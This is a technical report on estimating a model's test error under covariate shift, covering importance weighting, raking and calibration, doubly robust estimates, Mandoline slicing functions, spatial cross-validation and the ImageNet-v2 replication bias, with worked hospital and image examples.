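A weakness of telescoping is that each classifier trains on only two neighbouring datasets but must give a ratio at every input. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments, but thought it needed more study. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) found harm when telescoping used three intermediate datasets between two narrow normal distributions centred at −1 and 1. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on its own training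 distributions but inaccurate on the original two, so the product of their ratios was wrong. The paper replaces the chain with a single classifier that distinguishes the source, the target and all the intermediate distributions. The log ratio is then the difference between its outputs for target and source. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) proposes another score-based estimator, whose mean squared error at 40 nats was 0.72, compared with 500 for an earlier method.

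These methods solve only part of a tester's problem. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, a gap of 20 nats requires roughly $e^{20}$, or 485 million, labelled source examples even if the ratio is exact. At that distance, an accurate ratio is useful mainly for showing that the test can't work.

### Why a healthy effective sample size can mislead

The effective sample size measures how unequal the weights are, not whether they are correct. If an estimator failed completely and gave every patient a weight of 1, the 1,000 source patients would have an effective sample size of 1,000 and a predicted error of 8%. With the correct weights, the effective sample size is 390 and the predicted error is 15.5%.

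*Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (Burman, Gamalo and colleagues, 2026) shows a less obvious version of this failure. The task is to estimate a treatment's effect in ordinary patients from a randomised trial whose participants differ from them, which requires the same density ratio. Simulations with 2,000 trial participants compared weights from a logistic model of trial membership with weights from the paper's own method, which uses optimal transport (the way to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement) and also forces certain weighted averages to match the target.

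As Burman and colleagues moved two simulated populations apart, the effective sample size of their own weights fell from 828 to 134, while that of the logistic weights fell only from 899 to 644. The estimates that used the logistic weights had four to seven times the bias, even though most people would choose those weights based on effective sample size. At the weakest overlap, their 95% intervals contained the true effect about 58% of the time, compared with at least 93% for the other method. The logistic model missed much of the shift, such as changes in how the inputs vary together, so its weights stayed nearly equal. Burman and colleagues designed both the simulations and the method that did better, but this explanation doesn't depend on their method.

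Capping the weights can produce the same false reassurance. In *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026) tilted Californian housing records in opposite directions to make a source and a target, then drew 256 records from each. They generated outcomes between 0 and 1 from a known formula and estimated the target's mean outcome, which is the same task as estimating a mean loss. For kernel mean matching, they capped each weight at 10.

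| Strength of shift | Effective size, exact weights | Effective size, capped matching | Error, no weights | Error, exact weights | Error, capped matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 218 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 87 | 72 | 0.079 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 22 | 27 | 0.163 | 0.065 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 10 | 26 | 0.240 | 0.101 | 0.126 |

At strength 3, the capped weights had more than twice the effective sample size of the exact weights but a larger error. The true ratio there reaches about 4,740, so weights of at most 10 can't reproduce the target. Raising the cap from 5 to 100 cut the bias from 0.153 to 0.047 but also reduced the effective sample size from 52 to 4. At strength 2, the capped weights had a smaller error than the exact ones because capping removed more variance than it added bias.

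### Clipping, flattening and averaging

Clipping sets every weight above a limit to that limit, and flattening raises each weight to the power $\lambda$, as in weighted training. Both make the estimate more stable but add some bias, and the hospital example shows the size of this trade-off. The table uses self-normalised scores, and the typical error is the root mean square error, which combines bias and chance variation.

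| Weights | Predicted error | Effective size per 1,000 | Typical error, 1,000 patients | Typical error, 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 1,000 | 7.5 points | 8.0 points |
| Flattened, $\lambda=0.5$ | 11.5% | 747 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Clipped at 2 | 13.6% | 537 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Exact | 15.5% | 390 | 2.0 | 6.4 |

With 100 patients, clipping and flattening both improve on the exact weights. With 1,000, both do worse than the exact weights, because the bias stays the same while the chance variation shrinks. The clipping limit should therefore rise with the sample size. The best limit also depends on the bias, which the tester can't measure without target labels. As a compromise, the tester can compute the score under several limits. If the score keeps moving in one direction as the limit rises, clipping is probably still distorting it.

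Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit linear models with several exponents and average them instead of choosing one, using the data to set each model's share. If the linear family doesn't contain the true relation, the average does as well in large samples as the best possible combination of the candidates. If the family does contain the true relation, a penalty moves the average towards ordinary unweighted fitting.

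These results are about training, where the choice of exponent does no harm in the long run if the model family is correct. They don't apply to test scores, because a finished model's score converges to a different value for each exponent. In the hospital example, exponents of 0, 0.5 and 1 give 8%, 11.5% and 15.5%, and any average that includes the first two values is too low.

### Combining weights with a model of the loss

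The tester can also train a second model, $\hat h(x)$, to predict the first model's loss from the inputs. Averaging $\hat h$ over the target inputs gives an estimate of the target risk without any weights, but it is wrong if $\hat h$ is wrong. A doubly robust estimate adds a correction from the labelled source examples:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1{n_T}\sum_j\hat h(x^T_j)+\frac1{n_S}\sum_i\hat w(x_i)\big(\ell_i-\hat h(x_i)\big).$$

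If the tester has fitted both models on separate data, its bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w(x)-w(x))\,(r(x)-\hat h(x))\big].$$

This is the earlier formula with the loss replaced by the part of it that $\hat h$ fails to predict. The bias is zero if either model is right, and a product of two small errors if both are slightly wrong. Suppose the older patients' weight is 2.8 instead of 3.5, and $\hat h$ predicts an error rate of 17% for them instead of 20%. The estimate would be 2.8 points too low with plain weighting, 2.1 with the loss model alone, and only 0.4 with the combination.

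Because the errors multiply, Morrison and colleagues can allow flexible estimators. Roughly, each model's error only has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Lam, Li and Prusty (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, use the same formula with kernel mean matching to reduce variance. The weights multiply residuals, which tend to be smaller than the losses, so unequal weights add less variance. For one level of smoothness, their error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/4}$ for kernel mean matching alone. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* builds a similar correction from predicted labels and multiplies it by an estimated coefficient. When the coefficient is near zero, the result is close to the plain weighted score.

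The gain in precision can be negligible when each prediction is scored only as right or wrong. In the hospital example, even a perfect $\hat h$ would lower the standard error only from 2.01 points (self-normalised) to 1.99, because nearly all the variation comes from chance in individual outcomes. The main benefit of $\hat h$ there is protection against bias.

That protection fails if both models are wrong in the same places. Burman and colleagues simulated two such cases for a doubly robust estimate with logistic weights. In one, the two errors partly cancelled, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time. In the other, the errors reinforced each other, and coverage fell to 2.2%. The method also doesn't create overlap between the source and target populations. If the source hospital never treated patients over 80, the estimate for them depends entirely on how $\hat h$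 extrapolates.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends the method to source data in which only some people have labels, such as patients whom a doctor decided to test. Each labeled person's weight is the density ratio divided by their probability of having a label. If the hospital tests a quarter of its older patients, the weight of those tested rises from 3.5 to 14. On intensive-care records, estimates that corrected for both covariate shift and missing labels tracked the true target risk better than estimates that corrected for only one.

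### Intervals around a score with estimated weights

Estimating the weights changes how much a score varies between samples, and can make it vary less than exact weights would. Take again the sample of 1,000 source patients that happens to include 220 older ones, for which exact weights give a self-normalised score of 15.9%. A tester who estimates the source's age mix from these same patients would use weights of 0.70/0.22 = 3.18 and 0.30/0.78 = 0.385, which bring the score back to 15.5%. The estimated weights correct for the chance excess of older patients, but only if the tester estimates them from the labelled sample itself.

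*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) works out this effect for prediction intervals, whose coverage on the target is an average of yes/no outcomes, like an error rate. One simulation used 2,000 labelled examples and a safety margin meant to fail 10% of the time. Pournaderi set the margin with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on data redrawn with replacement. One version of the bootstrap kept the estimated weights fixed, and the other recomputed them for each redraw.

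| Source inputs used for the ratio | Target inputs | Variance compared with exact weights | Failures, weights fixed | Failures, weights recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sample of 2,000 | 2,000 | +31% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| The labelled sample | 500 | +69% | 16.8% | 10.2% |
| The labelled sample | 2,000 | +9% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| The labelled sample | 32,000 | −10% | 8.6% | 10.1% |

Testers should recompute the weights in every bootstrap sample. Even so, with unbounded weights and only 125 target inputs, intervals failed 12.9% of the time with recomputed weights and 16.9% with fixed weights. In that setting, a few very large weights determined both the score and its estimated variance, so samples with a large error tended to have a small margin. Pournaderi's theory also assumes that the ratio model has few parameters and the correct form. If the form is wrong, the same error affects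 every bootstrap sample, and the interval is centred on the wrong value.

Dependence between examples makes intervals too narrow for a different reason. Readings from a weather station on successive days resemble each other, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. If the correlation $\rho_k$ between losses depends only on how many steps $k$ apart they are, $n$ examples are worth

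$$\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(1-k/n)\,\rho_k}.$$

If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with distance, 1,000 readings carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. This reduction is separate from the one caused by unequal weights. Zaytsev and colleagues estimate the correlations from the inputs and from how smoothly the model's loss varies with them. They tested the resulting correction on 95% intervals for a frozen model's squared error. Coverage rose from 90% to 94% on Beijing air-pollution data, from 74% to 88% on American ozone data, and from 50% to 71% on weather data. The correction widens the interval without moving its centre, so it can't remove bias caused by the weights or by a changed relation between inputs and labels.

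### Checks a tester can run

The most direct check is to train a new classifier to tell the weighted source from the target, using inputs that were not used to estimate the weights. If the weights are right, its AUC should be close to 0.5. Clipping the hospital weights at 2 leaves 57% older patients in the weighted source instead of 70%. A classifier based on age would have an AUC of only 0.56, even though the predicted error is 2 points too low. The check also can't detect a difference that the classifier can't represent. A logistic classifier with no squared or combined terms might have an AUC close to 0.5 even with the logistic weights that failed in Burman and colleagues' simulations. The check can't detect much in regions where the target has many inputs and the source almost none, because there are too few source examples.

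Matching the inputs well doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the model's error either. In Zaytsev and colleagues' three monitoring datasets, kernel mean matching improved the estimate of the mean outcome every time. But testers want the frozen model's squared error, and kernel mean matching estimated that worse than no weighting did on two of the three datasets. Logistic weights estimated it slightly better than no weighting on all three.

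A tester who uses a classifier to estimate the ratio can check the classifier's calibration. About 90% of the inputs that it gives a 90% chance of coming from the target should come from the target. This check works for probabilities in the middle of the range. But the largest weights come from probabilities near 1, and the tester would need many thousands of inputs in that range to distinguish a probability of 0.999 from one of 0.9999.

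It also helps to estimate the ratio with several methods or settings and compare the predicted scores. If they range from 12% to 18%, the tester shouldn't report 15% with a margin of one point. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because methods that use the same features or the same cap can have the same error. Burman and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of sensitivity and a balance check with every effective sample size.

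None of these checks uses target labels, so none can detect a change in $p(y\mid x)$. Ulichney and Coston note that the covariate-shift assumption isn't directly testable from the data available before deployment. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* includes a comparison with independent simulations, for which the right answer is known. The tester's equivalent is a small labelled sample from the target, which can reveal any kind of error if the error is large enough. With 100 labelled patients and a true error rate of 15.5%, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, so a predicted error rate that is 3 points off would usually pass.

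## Matching a few chosen features instead of the whole distribution

Estimated density ratios are often inaccurate because they have to describe how two populations differ in every input at once. Calibration weighting only requires that a few summaries of the weighted source data, such as the share of older patients, equal those of the target. Survey statisticians use it to make a sample of respondents resemble a whole population. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) calls it the classical approach to survey adjustment and cites a 1992 paper by Deville and Särndal.

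### Raking by hand

Suppose the target hospital reports that 70% of its patients are 65 or over and 60% arrive as emergencies. In the source sample of 1,000 patients, those shares are 20% and 30%. Raking, the best-known form of calibration weighting, scales the source counts to fit the target's age shares, then scales the result to fit its admission shares, and repeats. The first step multiplies the counts of patients under 65 by 300/800 and the counts of patients 65 or over by 700/200.

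| Step | Under 65, planned | Under 65, emergency | 65 and over, planned | 65 and over, emergency | Share 65 and over | Share emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 30% |
| Fit age | 225 | 75 | 350 | 350 | 70% | 42.5% |
| Fit admission | 157 | 106 | 243 | 494 | 73.8% | 60% |
| Fit age | 179 | 121 | 231 | 469 | 70% | 59.0% |
| Fit admission | 175 | 123 | 225 | 477 | 70.2% | 60% |
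| Limit | 176 | 124 | 224 | 476 | 70% | 60% |

Each adjustment disturbs the shares the previous one corrected, but by less each time. Dividing the final counts by the starting ones gives weights of 0.29 for planned and 0.62 for emergency patients in the younger group, and 2.24 and 4.76 in the older group. The effective sample size is about 345, compared with 390 when the tester matches age alone.

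Raking preserves the link between age and admission type in the source data, where the odds of arriving as an emergency are three times as high for older patients as for younger ones. Scaling whole rows and columns can't change that ratio, so it is still three after raking.

The result also solves an optimisation problem. *Scalable and Efficient Multiple Imputation for Case-Cohort Studies via Influence Function-Based Supersampling* (2025) describes raking as the smallest change to a set of starting weights $d_i$ that meets the required totals, where the size of the change is

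$$\sum_i\Big(w_i\log\frac{w_i}{d_i}+d_i-w_i\Big).$$

Penalising squared changes in the weights instead gives linear calibration, which can produce negative weights. With equal starting weights, raking gives weights of the form $w_i=\exp(\lambda_0+\lambda^\top g(x_i))$, where $g(x)$ lists the matched features. Tsuboi and colleagues used this exponential model in their version of KLIEP, and fitting it to the same features without a penalty gives the same weights as raking.

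Sometimes no solution exists. If the source had no older emergency patients, every older patient would be a planned admission. The target shares would then require 70% of the weight on a group that can have at most 40%, and the procedure would alternate between the two adjustments forever. *weightflow* (2026), a package for survey weighting, warns when raking doesn't converge or when the required totals contradict each other.

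### When matching summaries is enough

Write $r(x)$ for the model's expected loss on input $x$. Calibrated weights $\hat w$ give each matched feature the same average that the true weights $w$ would give it, apart from sampling error. Subtracting any linear combination of those features from the loss therefore leaves the bias of the weighted score unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w-w)\,r\big]=\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w-w)\,(r-a-b^\top g)\big].$$

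If the loss is exactly $a+b^\top g(x)$ for some constants $a$ and $b$, the bias is zero even when the weights differ greatly from the density ratio. The bias is also zero if the weights equal the density ratio, which for raking requires the true ratio to be a product of one factor per matched feature. A doubly robust estimate gives the same double protection, but it requires the tester to fit a model of the loss, which matching does not.

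Two invented models show what the condition means. Both err on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones in the source, as in the earlier example, but they differ within each age group:

| | Under 65, planned | Under 65, emergency | 65 and over, planned | 65 and over, emergency | Raked estimate | Possible true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 8% | 18% | 22% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
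| Model B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 35% | 19.3% | 14% to 23% |

For model A, being older adds 14 points to the error rate and arriving as an emergency adds 4, regardless of the other feature, so the two reported shares determine the target error. Model B fails only on older emergency patients. They could make up anything from 30% to 60% of a hospital that reports these two shares, and raking assumes 47.6% because it keeps the link between age and admission type from the source data. If age and admission type were unrelated at the target hospital, the share would be 42% and the true error 17.6%.

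A tester who knows how many target examples have each combination of features can match those combinations directly, which survey statisticians call post-stratification. This would give the right answer for model B. But ten yes/no features have 1,024 combinations, many of which don't appear in a typical test set, while raking needs only ten shares, one for each feature.

The same weights can be used for every model because calibration uses no labels or losses, but whether they are adequate depends on the model, as A and B show. The tester can use labelled source data to check whether the loss varies much within the matched groups or depends on their combinations. Leaving a feature out of the weighting does no harm if its distribution within each group is the same in both populations, or if it doesn't affect the loss.

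### Using published summaries

Calibration can work without any records from the target. In *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, El-Hay and Yanover (2022) note that privacy rules and commercial interests restrict access to patient data, while summary statistics are much easier to share. In a forum post, *Call for collaborators*, they propose reweighting a hospital's own patients to match the "Table 1" of another site's publication, which usually summarizes who was in the study. The model's performance on the weighted patients then estimates its performance at the other site.

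Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, tested this kind of estimate against a known answer. They used 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme, as the target and simulated a biased source in which factors such as income and insurance affected who was included. Raking underestimated the target log loss (a penalty on inaccurate probabilities) by 0.01 on average. Two other calibration methods, one of which also matched variances, did about the same.

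Liu and colleagues' own method computes an upper bound on the loss for cases where the tester has identified only some of the causes of selection. The bound was at or above the true loss, within a small tolerance, in 97% of tasks, compared with 79% for raking. This comparison favours the bound because the bound is meant to err on the high side. It was 0.06 too high on average. Raking was closer to the true loss on average but less safe for a tester who wants to avoid approving a bad model. On two tasks with a real shift, from one Boston hospital to All of Us, they report that the bound came much closer to the true loss than the calibration methods did.

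### Mandoline

Images and text have no obvious equivalent of age and admission type. In *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022), users supply one by writing slicing functions, each of which answers a yes/no question about an input, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". A slicing function can use existing metadata or a rough rule, and it may abstain. Mandoline then estimates the density ratio from the outputs of these functions alone.

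The theory sorts the properties of an input into four groups:

- $g$: properties that shift, matter for the loss and are known to the user.
- $h$: properties that shift and matter, but that the user missed.
- $a$: properties that shift but have no bearing on the labels or the loss.
- $b$: properties that don't shift once the others are given.

Weighting by the density ratio of $g$ and $h$ together gives the target risk, so the tester can ignore $a$ and $b$. If $h$ is empty, the slices are enough. Otherwise, the error bound includes a term for how much the distribution of $h$ given $g$ differs between source and target, and more data doesn't reduce that term.

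Ignoring irrelevant properties can make an estimate possible when plain weighting can't produce one. In an example from the paper, one input variable shifts moderately, while another lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target. No source example then occurs in the target, so every exact weight is zero. If the loss doesn't depend on the second variable, weighting on the first alone solves the problem. But the tester can't check that condition on the source data, which contain no negative values of the second variable, and has to know from elsewhere that it holds.

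Mandoline splits the source data in two, fits the exponential version of KLIEP to the slices on one half, and applies the resulting weights to the model's scores on the other. The fit can include pairs of related slices as well as single ones. Users can also state how reliable they think each slicing function is, separately for source and target, and the method adjusts the ratio accordingly.

The experiments compared Mandoline with ordinary density-ratio methods applied to all the features. The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points:

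| Task | No weights | Classifier | Kernel mean matching | uLSIF | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, with more blurred photographs | 1.74 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| Toxic comments, with a new mix of groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs, three answers | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Sentence pairs, two answers | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

In the face experiment, 1% of source photographs and 30% of target photographs were blurred, and the only slice was the metadata label for blur. The model was right on 97.5% of sharp photographs and 91% of blurred ones, so a simple weighted average approximates the target accuracy: 0.7 × 97.5% + 0.3 × 91% ≈ 95.6%. This shows how well the method works when the user knows exactly what changed. Mandoline also had the right slices in the comment experiment, but the classifier did slightly better without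 them. Mandoline's error there stayed at about 0.1 points when keyword rules, such as looking for "man" or "men", replaced the metadata.

The sentence-pair tasks are a harder test. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the target, MNLI, draws on many more kinds of writing than the source, SNLI. Nobody had a list of what had changed, so Chen and colleagues built nine slices from the model's behaviour, three based on its answer and six on its uncertainty. With three possible answers, the largest error across eight models was 5.9 points, compared with 14.6 or more for the other methods. The predicted ranking also agreed well with the true one (Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.79). With two possible answers, all three ordinary weighting methods did worse than no weighting.

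Mandoline's error can depend heavily on the choice of slices, as a test with a deliberately difficult target shows. HANS is a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it half of the time. In SNLI, the second sentence doesn't follow in only 1.7% of such pairs. The experiment added 1% of HANS to the source and used the rest as the target. With a single slice for reused words, the error was 16.9 points. Adding slices for negation, word order, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty lowered it to 5.9. A classifier trained to separate source from target had an error of 1.2 by itself, and adding its output as another slice lowered Mandoline's error to 0.6.

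Without target labels, a tester would see that the prediction changed with each new slice but not that the error shrank. The classifier's success is also a reason not to rely entirely on intuition about what has changed. A tester can use both the classifier and intuition, as in the last step of this experiment, and treat a large disagreement between them as a sign that the slices omit something.

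### Weighting a map's test errors by place and distance

Models that map pollution or soil use measurements at a few sites to predict values at every point on the map. The same sites serve as the test set, but people rarely place them at random. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, correct for this with target-weighted cross-validation, which uses raking to weight the held-out errors.

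Their method matches both environmental conditions and the distance to the nearest training site. Distance matters because nearby places resemble each other. In leave-one-out cross-validation, a held-out site in a cluster always has a training site close by, whereas much of the map may be far from any site and harder to predict. The distance to the nearest training site depends on the training data as well as the place, but the tester can compute it for every point on the map and so knows its target distribution.

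If a test produces no long distances, weighting can't add them. To create them, Brenning and Suesse leave out one site and also remove its neighbours from the training data, within a radius that varies at random. They then divide distance and each environmental variable into a few ranges and weight the errors by raking, so that each range's share of the total weight equals its share of the map.

They tested this on simulated maps with 200 measurement sites, where they could compute the true error over a grid of 10,000 points. The sites were placed at random, in clusters or mostly towards one side, and the noise variance rose fourfold across the map. Ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error when the sites were clustered or concentrated on one side. Holding out whole blocks of neighbouring sites tended to overestimate it, because too many predictions were then made far from the remaining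 sites. Weighting by distance alone removed the bias for the clustered sites but not for the concentrated ones.

Raking on distance and environment was nearly unbiased in every design and for both models tested, a random forest and a geostatistical model. The same was true of importance-weighted cross-validation with a logistic classifier, applied to the same kind of held-out predictions. A second simulation with 18 environmental variables gave a similar result. These experiments support weighting by the right descriptors of the task, but they give no reason to prefer raking over a classifier.

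Matching more features quickly reduced the effective sample size. With concentrated sites, it was 99% of the number of held-out predictions when matching distance alone, 40% after adding the main environmental variable, and 19% with more variables and narrower ranges. Two of the extra features had no effect on the outcome. The average error of the estimates hardly changed, though Brenning and Suesse also pulled the weights towards equality in the versions that matched more features.

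They then applied the method to maps of nitrogen dioxide, a traffic pollutant, across Germany in 2018. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Weighting lowered the estimated root mean square error by about 15 to 35%, whereas the simulations had needed an upward correction. Pollution varies more in cities, so too many of the stations are in places where it is hard to predict.

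A rough calculation shows that a change of this size is plausible. The errors of a linear model had three times as much variance in urban areas as in rural ones. If half the stations are urban but only 2% of the map is, averaging over the map instead of the stations lowers the mean squared error from 2 to 1.04 times the rural variance, and its square root by 28%.

The true error across the maps is unknown, because nobody measured nitrogen dioxide at most of the points. Raking and the classifier both gave lower error estimates, but they used the same stations, so both estimates are wrong if the few rural stations stand in atypical places. The effective sample size was also only 63. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimated error has a relative uncertainty of about 9%, compared with 3% for 503 equally weighted stations. Chance could therefore account for part of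 the smaller reductions.

The lower figure is also weighted by area. Someone using the map to estimate what residents breathe would want errors weighted by population instead, and the urban stations might represent that target much better.

### How ImageNet-v2 matched on a noisy measurement

Calibration assumes that the tester can measure the matched features, and ImageNet-v2 shows what happens when those measurements are noisy. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers have used as a benchmark for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, ImageNet-v2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original, which they attributed to slightly "harder" images.

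They had tried to keep the difficulty equal. They showed each photograph to about ten annotators and measured its selection frequency, the share who accepted the proposed label. For each kind of object, they then drew new photographs from a pool of Flickr candidates so that the selection frequencies had the same distribution as in the original ImageNet. In this report's terms, the candidates are the source, the original ImageNet is the target, and the selection frequency is the matched feature.

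Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this matching makes the new set harder even if the measurement errors average to zero. In an invented example, photographs are either clear, with a label that 90% of all annotators would accept, or murky, with a label that 60% would accept. The original set is 80% clear, and the candidate pool is 20% clear. Ten annotators look at each photograph.

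Take the photographs that exactly eight of the ten accept. A clear photograph gets this score 19% of the time and a murky one 12% of the time. Because the two collections start with such different mixes, the same score means different things:

| Photographs with a score of 8 out of 10 | Clear | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the original set | 87% | 86% |
| From the candidate pool | 29% | 69% |

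Many of the candidates with a high score are murky photographs that got it by chance. If the experimenter matches the whole distribution of scores, only 54% of the photographs in the new set are clear, compared with 80% in the original. The new set's true acceptance rate is 76% instead of 84%, although the recorded scores match perfectly. The accuracy of a model that is right on 80% of clear photographs and 50% of murky ones would drop from 74% on the original set to 66% on the new one.

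Matching on the recorded score assumes that accuracy depends on the score in the same way in both collections. This covariate shift assumption may hold for the true acceptance rate, but it fails for the recorded score because the same score corresponds to a different mix of photographs in each collection.

More annotators reduce the bias but never remove it completely. Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for the case where the true rates follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ among candidates, and $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ in the original. With $n$ annotators, the matched set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool, and the pool's share is

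$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}.$$

For $\alpha=\beta=2$, that is 29% with ten annotators and 9% with forty.

The problem can't be detected from the scores used for matching, because matching makes them agree. Recht and colleagues measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original set and 73% for the new one. When Engstrom and colleagues collected fresh judgements from 40 annotators per photograph, they found 85.2% and 80.7%. They also screened their annotators more strictly, which probably explains why both figures rose but not why they differ, since the annotators couldn't tell which set a photograph came from.

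The original judgements show the same pattern. Repeating the matching with five annotators instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points. Matching on five judgements and holding out the rest showed that the five overstated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how large the accuracy gap would be if the true selection frequencies matched. They used three methods:

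| Correction | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweight by the new 40-annotator scores | 5.7 |
| Also extrapolate to unlimited annotators (jackknife) | 4.6 |
| Model the true selection frequencies directly | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The jackknife estimates the remaining bias by recomputing the result with one annotator left out at a time. The last method replaces the jackknife with an explicit model, in which the true frequencies follow a mixture of three beta distributions and accuracy varies smoothly with them. Reweighting by better measurements, without either refinement, accounts for 6 of the 8.1 points of reduction.

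The correction is consistent with Recht and colleagues' finding that the new images were harder, and it explains much of the extra difficulty as a result of the matching. It also weakens their observation that each point gained on the original set brought more than a point on the new one, since the estimated gain falls from 1.13 points to 1.01 ± 0.09.

The remaining 3.6 points could have several causes. Some annotators accept more labels than others, which adds noise that the correction ignores. The original photographs had also passed two rounds of judgement several years apart, while the new ones had passed only the later round. Overfitting to the old test set could also contribute. In the conference version of the paper, Engstrom and colleagues add that the original data alone contained too few judgements to estimate the corrected accuracy. They also note that ecologists and researchers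 on causal effects had described similar biases decades earlier.

The same bias can affect a slicing function. In the face photograph example, 1% of the source and 30% of the target photographs are blurred. If a blur detector is right 90% of the time on both blurred and sharp photographs, it flags 10.8% of the source and 34% of the target. But only 8% of the flagged source photographs are blurred, compared with 79% of the flagged target ones. Weighting by the flag therefore raises the share of blurred photographs in the source from 1% to only 2.9%, and the predicted accuracy is 97.3%, when the true figure is about 95.6%.

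The tester can avoid the error here by checking the source photographs for blur by hand. Based on the detector's known error rates, the true share of blurred photographs in the target is (34% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 30%. Weighting the hand-checked source photographs to that share gives the right accuracy.

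## When the relation between inputs and labels also changes

Even exact weights can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and labels. In the hospital example, if the model errs on 30% of older patients at the new hospital instead of 20%, the true error is 22.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 15.5%.

A single hidden variable, such as unrecorded frailty, can cause this. Suppose the model errs on 40% of frail older patients and 10% of other older patients at both hospitals. If a third of older patients are frail at the source and two thirds at the target, the model's error rate for all older patients is 20% at the source and 30% at the target.

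Unlabelled records can't reveal the gap. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even a tester who knows the whole source distribution and the target's input distribution can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible $p_T(y\mid x)$. Covariate shift and label shift are both such assumptions, and they can give different accuracy estimates from the same data.

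In the flu clinic example, the same rise in fevers leads to different error rates under covariate shift and label shift. Fever occurs in 90% of visitors with flu and 10% of visitors without it, and a model diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever. When 2% of visitors have flu, 11.6% have a fever and the model misdiagnoses 10% of visitors. Later, the share with a fever rises to 26%. Under covariate shift, the model's error rate rises to 22%, because most of the extra fevers have other causes. Under label shift, the extra fevers come from a flu outbreak, and the error rate stays at 10%.

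Methods that don't use weights have the same limitation. Garg and colleagues propose one that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the model's error rate on the source data. The predicted error on the target data is then the share of target examples below that threshold. On image and text benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But a model's confidence depends only on the inputs, so the method would give the new hospital the same prediction whether or not its older patients were frailer.

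### Covariate shift depends on the choice of x

If both hospitals recorded frailty, covariate shift would hold again. The weights would be 0.375 for younger patients, 7 for frail older patients and 1.75 for other older patients, and the weighted error would be the correct 22.5%. The extra variable would reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 source patients from 390 to 264.

The target data often don't contain the variable. In *Weight a Minute*, Stewart, Brantner and colleagues (2025) simulated weighting a diabetes trial to several possible target populations. One was drawn from the US census, which records age, sex, race and ethnicity but not conditions such as hypertension. They also warn that weighting can't make up for a badly chosen target dataset. In their data, 77% of diabetes patients had hypertension, compared with 24% of all patients in the same network of health systems.

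Reducing the inputs can also destroy covariate shift where it originally held. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that a reduced set of features must be sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in $x$ that helps to predict the label, to preserve covariate shift for every target that the source covers. In one example, 30% of the source is positive, and $x$ is a single measurement that averages 0 for the source's negative cases and 1.5 for its positive ones. The target has the same $p(y\mid x)$ but higher measurements, averaging 2.5, so about 76% of it is positive. Suppose a tester keeps only a classifier's yes/no answer, using the threshold that is best for the source, and assumes that a "yes" is as likely to be right in both populations. The tester would estimate that only 63% of the target is positive, because a typical "yes" in the target comes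 from a higher measurement and is more often right than in the source.

Label shift doesn't have this weakness, because if the inputs of each class have the same distribution in both populations, anything computed from those inputs also has the same distribution within each class.

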